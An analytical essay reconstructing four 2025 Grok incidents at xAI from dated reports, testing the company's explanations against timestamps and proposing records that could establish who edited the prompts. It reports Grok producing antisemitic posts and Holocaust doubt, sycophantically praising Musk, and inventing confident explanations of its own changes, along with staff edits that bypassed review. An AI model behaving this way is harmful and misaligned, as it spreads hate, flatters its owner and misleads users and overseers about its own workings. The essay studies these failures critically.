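### February: a line to protect Musk and Trump

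xAI released Grok 3 on February 17, 2025, and some of its answers soon embarrassed the company. On February 22, The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reported that Grok had called Musk the biggest purveyor of misinformation. When users asked who in the United States deserved the death penalty, it had listed Trump first. xAI added a prompt line to stop Grok commenting on death penalty cases and promised a permanent fix once it had found the cause.

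A day later, users reported the line telling Grok to ignore sources that said Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, xAI's cofounder, doesn't say in the quoted posts when the line was added, but the embarrassing answers came first, and the line was aimed at them. Babuschkin more or less conceded that purpose when he wrote that the employee responsible thought the change would help.

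His account of how it happened comes in two versions. In the post that Nolan quotes, the employee acted "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". But The Decoder reports an explanation that xAI's review missed the change before a larger update went live. Both can be true if a reviewer approved the update without reading it closely. The second version spreads the responsibility more widely, though, because at least one colleague had a chance to stop the edit.

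The death penalty line makes it more believable that an employee acted without an order from Musk. Staff were already patching embarrassing answers through the prompt that week, so a second such patch would not have needed a special instruction. Musk's own remarks add little. Scientific American's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Has Started Reciting Climate Denial Talking Points* quotes a post from some time that February, in which he complained that "woke" material was tough to remove even from Grok because the internet had so much of it. That complaint would fit almost any edit that moved Grok to the right, and it doesn't mention misinformation about Musk.

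Babuschkin said that xAI reversed the change as soon as users pointed it out. The answers Nolan received for Fortune are consistent with this, since Grok wrote that Musk "amplifies disinformation", though it added that he was "not the top dog".

Seven weeks later, on April 13, The Decoder found that Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation on X. Grok called the question difficult and inconclusive, and suggested that so-called misinformation might only be a departure from a "mainstream narrative". Grok 2 and Grok 3 both answered this way, even after rewording and follow-up questions. That both models changed together suggests a shared cause, such as a prompt or a search setting, rather than new weights.

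The Decoder took the consistency of the answers as a sign of intentional modification. The consistency is good evidence that the answers had really changed, but an accidental change to a shared component would be just as consistent. The change began sometime between late February and April 13, and the February explanation that an employee hadn't "absorbed xAI's culture" does not account for it.

The February evidence supports the fairly strong claim that someone at xAI deliberately edited the prompt to shield Musk and Trump after Grok had criticized them. This is mostly because the text of the line is known and xAI admitted to it. We cannot tell from the dates whether Musk asked for the edit.

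### May: a change timed to the minute

On Wednesday, May 14, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) describes a baseball podcast that asked for the shortstop Gunnar Henderson's statistics. Grok gave them and then discussed attacks on white farmers. The behaviour lasted a few hours.

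xAI's explanation came late on Thursday, after the company had ignored reporters' questions for more than a day, according to Platformer. It blamed an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the bot on X, at about 3:15 a.m. "PST" on May 14. The change had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic.

The time xAI gave, 3:15 a.m. PST, is ambiguous by an hour. California was on daylight time in May, so 3:15 a.m. local time was 10:15 UTC, but "PST" literally means standard time, which would make it 11:15 UTC. xAI probably meant local time. Under either reading, an off-topic reply from before 10:15 UTC would contradict the statement. The collection of Grok's posts by Migliarini and colleagues has up to one conversation for every 72 seconds of that month, which should be dense enough for this test if enough of the replies escaped deletion.

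The reported times and the content of Grok's replies both fit xAI's account. A single instruction about South Africa would explain why Grok raised that one subject under posts about baseball and television, whereas a general shift to the right would not. Platformer reports that two computer scientists who spoke to 404 Media also suspected the prompt.

xAI's explanation is less convincing for a later answer. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* reports that Grok expressed doubt that six million Jews were killed in the Holocaust, because "numbers can be manipulated for political narratives". xAI attributed this to the same unauthorized change. But an instruction about one political topic doesn't obviously lead to doubts about another, and the South Africa replies had stopped within hours. The explanation works only if the altered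 prompt, or some remnant of it, was still active when Grok answered the Holocaust question. Researchers could check this by comparing the time encoded in the post's ID with the time xAI restored the prompt, if the company released that time.

xAI did not name the person responsible. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that whoever made the edit had got around the company's review process. The Decoder later wrote that a staffer had "unilaterally" added the material, which is firmer than xAI's statement. "Unauthorized" means that the change lacked the approval xAI's rules require. An employee acting alone would fit that description, and so would an employee who skipped the review because someone senior had asked for the change.

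Musk had often shared claims of disproportionate violence against white South Africans, and he posted several more the day after the incident. DiResta noted that he had not acknowledged Grok's behaviour, although he had posted about South African politics and a video game character. His silence is hard to interpret, because an owner might keep quiet if he had ordered the change or if his lawyers were still trying to find out what had happened.

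At most, the evidence supports the claim that someone with access to xAI's systems changed the prompt on May 14 to make Grok say something particular about South Africa. Given the subject, the change was probably connected to Musk's opinions on South Africa, but those were public, and anyone at the company could have acted on them.

### July: two different sets of instructions

The July incident is harder to follow because two sets of instructions were involved. xAI published one set, which told Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased and not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. It blamed the antisemitic posts on the other. The known times, converted to Pacific time, are:

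| Pacific time | Event |
|---|---|
| Saturday, July 5 | Grok tells an X user about "pervasive ideological biases" in Hollywood |
| Sunday, July 6, 4:01 p.m. | xAI adds new lines to the published prompts |
| Sunday, July 6, 7:56 p.m. | A news site reports Grok's answers about "Jewish execs" |
| Monday, July 7, about 11 p.m. | A code update attaches old instructions to the bot on X |
| Tuesday, July 8, morning | xAI notices the bad replies |
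| Tuesday, July 8, about 3:13 p.m. | xAI disables the bot on X |

The second row comes from *xAI updated Grok to be more 'politically incorrect'*, which gives the time as 7:01 p.m. Eastern on Sunday. That was 23:01 UTC on Sunday, so converting to UTC does not explain why Quiroz-Gutierrez dates the change to Monday. xAI may have deployed the lines a day after publishing them, or one of the dates may be wrong.

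xAI gave its account of the incident in a thread that *Groks instructies* reproduces in full. By this account, the update affected a "code path upstream" of the bot, meaning software that prepares a request before the model receives it. The update unexpectedly added a block of deprecated instructions, ones the company had stopped using. They had been live for 16 hours when xAI disabled the bot, a figure that agrees with the two clock times. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the same start time and duration.

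xAI said it had run experiments to find which instructions were responsible, including ablations, in which engineers remove one part at a time and see what changes. It identified three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. Together, as quoted by Willison, they made Grok reinforce whatever leanings were already in a thread, "including any hate speech".

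The faulty update plausibly explains the posts on July 8, but it cannot explain the earlier ones, because Amin's article about the "Jewish execs" answers appeared about 27 hours before the update. Fast Company's *Inside Elon Musk's Grok* (2025) describes what seems to be the same exchange, which began on a Saturday with a reply about propaganda and "anti-white stereotypes" in films. Another user then asked which group was responsible. The Saturday was almost certainly July 5, because the follow-up was in the news by Sunday evening.

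That first reply also came before xAI published its new prompt lines. xAI may have changed Grok before publishing the new text, in time for Musk's July 4 announcement of an improved Grok. The question may also have been leading, or Grok may occasionally have given such answers all along. A June reply quoted by eWeek, in which Grok called claims of "Jewish control" antisemitic, is weak evidence against the last explanation because it is only one reply. This evidence is not enough to date an onset to July 5, but it is enough to show that the July 7 update explains the worst posts and not the whole shift.

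xAI's own first reaction pointed elsewhere too. On Tuesday it removed the published line about politically incorrect claims, as NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports. The account it gave several days later blamed different wording. This need not be suspicious. On July 10 Willison also guessed that the published lines were the cause, and a company in a hurry might well remove the obvious suspect before finishing its experiments.

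Some outside evidence supports the claim that the added instructions were old. One told Grok not to "blindly defer to mainstream authority or media", and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that a prompt from about two months earlier contained much the same warning. The line about offending people does not appear in the published history. It may predate xAI's first published prompts, or xAI may not have published it.

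xAI also said that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". The programmer Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, objected that a small prompt change does not push other companies' models into Nazism, so a model that reacts this way must have weak safeguards of its own. The objection can be tested, because xAI has released the added instructions. An analyst could send them to several companies' models, together with the posts Grok was answering, and count the hateful replies. If only xAI's models produce many, the faulty code was the trigger but the model was part of the cause.

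#### What Musk said and what xAI put back

Musk gave the first explanation on July 9, writing that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, according to CBS News. xAI's later account agrees with his about how the bot behaved. But Musk emphasized the users who manipulated Grok, while xAI described company instructions that made it easy to manipulate.

xAI noticed the problem in the morning but did not disable the bot until 3:13 p.m., so for at least the last three of the 16 hours, the bot kept posting while the company knew of it. In May, xAI had promised more checks on prompt changes and a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The faulty update apparently got past the checks because it changed the prompt indirectly, through code.

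The correction was also partial. xAI deleted the old instructions, but The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior* found that the revised prompts still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, now provided that it had "empirical evidence, rather than anecdotal claims". The prompts' warning about biased viewpoints now covered X users as well as the media. The Times analysis dates the return of the permission to July 15, a few days later than The Decoder's article implies, perhaps because xAI keeps separate prompts for the bot and the chat assistant.

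These edits are stronger evidence of xAI's intent than the timing is. xAI instructed Grok to distrust the media and to make politically incorrect claims, withdrew one of these instructions after a scandal, and then restored it in a more careful form. It therefore wanted Grok to do both, though it probably did not want Grok to praise Hitler.

### November: praise for Musk

In November Grok began to praise Musk extravagantly on X. Know Your Meme's *Grok 4.1 Glazing Elon Musk* (2025), a user-submitted page that the site was still checking, has the most detailed chronology. On November 18 a user asked Grok to describe Musk's physique, mind and relationship with his children. Grok called him "lean and wiry" and wrote that his mind operates "at genius level". A day later it rated him fitter than the singer Billie Eilish and ahead of the basketball player LeBron James in "holistic fitness".

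On November 20 Musk wrote that "earlier today" Grok had been "manipulated by adversarial prompting into saying absurdly positive things about me". Adversarial prompting means wording a request to trick a model into misbehaving. Some users certainly tried this, and by then they were competing to make Grok declare Musk the best at increasingly disgusting things. Engadget's *Elon Musk blames 'adversarial prompting' after Grok spewed embarrassing, sycophantic praise* mentions a claim that he would be "a better communist than Joseph Stalin".

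The first dated example doesn't fit his explanation. It came two days before the day he mentioned, and the question contained no trick. The user later mocked the answer as "servile flattery", so he was probably hoping for something embarrassing, but his wording didn't ask for praise. Asking whether Musk or James is fitter isn't adversarial either.

*Grok's Elon Musk worship is getting weird* (The Verge, 2025) contains more evidence against this explanation. When its reporter asked the private chatbot to compare Musk and James, it answered that James had "a significantly better physique". If the wording of the question were the whole cause, the private version should have been about as easy to lead. One answer is weak evidence, and physique is not quite the same as fitness. But it does suggest looking at what differs between the products, such as the prompt, the search settings or the posts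 that Grok reads in a thread.

#### Did Grok 4.1 cause it?

Many users blamed Grok 4.1, which xAI announced on November 17, the day before that first example. But xAI had been giving the model to a growing share of users on X and in its apps from November 1 to 14, without announcing it, so the timing matches less closely than the announcement date suggests. If the model's weights caused the praise, some X users should have received such answers in early November. Searching archives for Grok's replies about Musk from those two weeks would be a good test.

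Grok 4.1 became more sycophantic in general. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) lists sycophancy among the "concerning propensities" that the company measures. According to The Decoder's *Grok 4.1 tops emotional intelligence scores yet drifts into sycophancy*, the sycophancy score rose from 0.07 for Grok 4 to 0.19 for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 0.23 without it. The Decoder suspects that training for emotional intelligence caused the increase, which would be a side effect like the one in OpenAI's flattery update.

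But the sycophancy score measures how readily the model agrees with users who are wrong, and a model eager to please a user who despises Musk should criticize him. General sycophancy would therefore explain the praise only if something else directed it at Musk. Asking Grok to compare James with other executives would help test this. If Grok also rated Sam Altman fitter than James, both Musk's explanation and general sycophancy would be more plausible. If it rated only Musk above James, the slant was specific to its owner.

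The Verge noticed that xAI had also updated Grok's published prompts three days before the article appeared. The additions banned "snarky one-liners" and told Grok not to base its answers on beliefs stated by Musk, xAI or Grok itself. The timing makes the edit a strong candidate, but its text should discourage the praise, and The Verge found nothing in it that clearly explained the praise. Naming Musk in the prompt might make Grok more likely to bring him up, which an analyst could check by running the prompt with and without that line. The line closely resembles the instruction that xAI added in July to stop Grok 4 looking up Musk's opinions. xAI said then that "a fix to the underlying model is in the works", according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025), but four months later it was still relying on a prompt instruction.

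Many of the posts then disappeared. When Engadget asked about the deletions, xAI replied only "Legacy Media Lies". Grok was praising Musk on X by November 18, in answer to both ordinary and baited questions, but when and why this began is not known.

### The incidents side by side

| | February | May | July | November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First dated sign | Users find the prompt line, February 23 | Off-topic replies, May 14 | Hollywood reply, July 5 | Praise of Musk, November 18 |
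| Time given for the change | None | 3:15 a.m., May 14 | About 11 p.m., July 7 | None |
| Musk beforehand | "Woke" content is hard to remove (day unclear) | Shares claims about violence against white South Africans | Announces an improved Grok | No related promise in the log |
| Musk or xAI afterwards | xAI: Musk "was not involved" | Musk posts about South Africa, not Grok | Musk: Grok was "too compliant" | Musk: "adversarial prompting" |
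| Explanation | An employee's unapproved edit | An unauthorized edit by an unnamed person | Old instructions revived by a code update | Manipulation by users |
| Correction | Line removed after users complained | Replies stop within hours | Bot disabled, old instructions deleted | Posts deleted |
| Does the explanation fit the dates? | Yes, but not the similar answers in April | Yes for South Africa, doubtful for the Holocaust answer | Yes for July 8, no for July 5 and 6 | Only for the later, baited answers |

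In both February and May, users noticed the problem before xAI explained it. An analyst should check how much of an explanation was already public before drawing conclusions from its candor. In February the system prompt line was already circulating, so xAI revealed little by admitting to it. The name of the person who wrote it would have been new information.

### Why a precise time does not identify a person

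xAI's statement about May gives the time of the edit to within minutes, and this precision can make the statement seem more complete than it is. A time of 3:15 a.m. lets an engineer find the right entry in a log. It lets an outsider check whether the replies began afterwards. Both are facts about the change. The person who wanted it could have asked for it a minute or a month earlier, or could have been the one typing.

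The logged time of the change makes it neither more nor less likely that Musk was behind it. Few people are at work at that hour, but an employee may work at night, live in another time zone or schedule a change in advance, and in any of these cases could have been following an order.

The speed of a correction is almost as uninformative. A company will want to undo an accident quickly, and it will also want to quickly undo an order from its owner that made headlines around the world. Suppose, with invented numbers, that xAI would reverse an employee's unapproved edit within a day 95 percent of the time, and an embarrassing order from Musk 90 percent of the time. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.90, or about 1.06. Someone who thought the two explanations equally likely would, after seeing a reversal within a day, raise the probability that an employee was responsible from 50 to about 51 percent.

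It is more useful to look at what a company does after public attention fades. If a policy failed because it was carried out clumsily, the company often brings it back in a better form, but it has no reason to repeat an accident. Grok's permission to be politically incorrect roughly followed the first pattern. Its softer answers in April about Musk and misinformation may be another example, but nobody outside xAI knows what caused them.

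### Grok's explanation of its own climate answers

Reporters sometimes ask the chatbot why it changed, as a shortcut. In May 2025 Andrew Dessler, a climate scientist at Texas A&M University, asked Grok whether climate change is an urgent threat to the planet. Grok cited findings from NASA and NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere, then set them against the claims of people who play down the danger. Dessler, who has tested various AI models for years, said earlier versions of Grok had not done this. A reporter from E&E News got similar answers, including that the threat's "immediacy depends on perspective, geography, and timeframe".

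When the reporter then asked Grok about the shift, it replied that people had criticized it for progressive-leaning answers and that xAI, "under Elon Musk's direction", had taken steps to make it "politically neutral", which could amplify climate scepticism. Scientific American, which reprinted the story, presents the reply as Grok acknowledging the change and as support for Dessler's observation.

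Grok's reply doesn't support the explanation, because Grok normally has no access to xAI's internal messages or review records, and training changes a model's weights without leaving it a memory of who asked for the training or why. It can still write a plausible explanation from articles and posts about xAI, either in its training data or found by live search. The likely source here is Musk's public promise in 2023 to move Grok "closer to politically neutral". An analyst who entered that promise in the statement log and then counted Grok's reply as confirmation would be counting Musk's remark twice.

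The question also included the claim that Grok's answers had shifted. A simple control is to open a new chat and ask why its climate answers have become more alarmed. If Grok explains that change just as confidently, its explanations don't depend on what happened, and their likelihood ratio is close to 1.

Grok's answers to the climate question are evidence, unlike its explanation of them, and they date the change better than the E&E News story does. In February, The Decoder listed warnings about climate change among the positions on which Grok 3 contradicted its owner's side. By April 13, Grok was saying that the "threat level" depends "on perspective and priorities". So the hedging began more than a month before E&E News reported it, probably in the same seven weeks as the change in the answers about misinformation. One edit might have caused both, but the unauthorized change of May 14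 came too late to have started the hedging.

Grok's recitals of its own prompt deserve a little more trust than its explanations, because the prompt is in its input and it can copy the text. The line that users found in February turned out to be real. In May, Grok gave the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci what it presented as the text of the unauthorized change, and Platformer rightly warned readers that chatbots make things up. xAI later confirmed the change, but not the wording Grok had given. A recital is good evidence if several people get the same text word for word in separate new chats with search off.

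Even if Grok recited its instructions accurately, that would not show who wrote them. DiResta quotes Grok calling the earlier incident a "lone wolf move", but Grok's output could not establish whether anyone else was involved. The phrase closely follows the explanation xAI had already given in public.

### Records that could settle authorship

The most direct evidence would be xAI's code-review records, which show who wrote an ordinary change, who approved it and when it went live. They could help test the two versions of the February explanation, because the edit should have an approval if a reviewer missed it but none if nobody checked it. For May, the access logs should show which account bypassed the review. For July, the change history would show when the company stopped using the old instructions and whether the engineer who made the update knew they were still there. For November,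 comparing the settings for the X bot and the private chatbot would probably reveal more than any document about Grok 4.1.

An account name identifies only the person who made the edit. The log looks the same whether a manager asked for the change in conversation or the employee thought of it alone. The public GitHub repository is even weaker evidence, since the person who uploaded a file may have had nothing to do with writing it.

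Internal messages can fill this gap. A request from Musk, dated before the edit and naming the answer he wanted changed, would be strong evidence of an order. A message in which an employee proposes the edit because Musk would like it would support the idea that staff anticipated his wishes. Messages sent after the edit are weaker evidence, because everyone involved has an interest in how the edit is explained. The analyst also needs to know who selected the messages, since a company can release the few that support its account and withhold the rest.

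Court filings are useful mainly because a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents and can put witnesses under oath. But a complaint contains one side's allegations, which journalists often quote as though a court had established them. Emails attached as exhibits and sworn testimony deserve much more weight than the summary on the first page.

**Former staff** may know about spoken instructions that no record contains. The reliability of their accounts depends on whether they saw the events themselves, when they left, and whether they have a dispute with the company or a financial interest in it. Two former employees who give the same account are more convincing if neither got it from the other or from the press. The obvious witness for February is the engineer Babuschkin blamed, who could say whether anyone had asked for the line. The engineer would also have a motive to shift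 some of the blame to others, so the testimony would need checking against the review record.

In the week of the May incident, DiResta proposed that companies routinely publish prompts with their version history, keep audit trails, and disclose when they manually adjust a model in response to a news cycle, a regulator or an executive's decision. Only the last proposal addresses authorship, because a published prompt doesn't show who asked for it.
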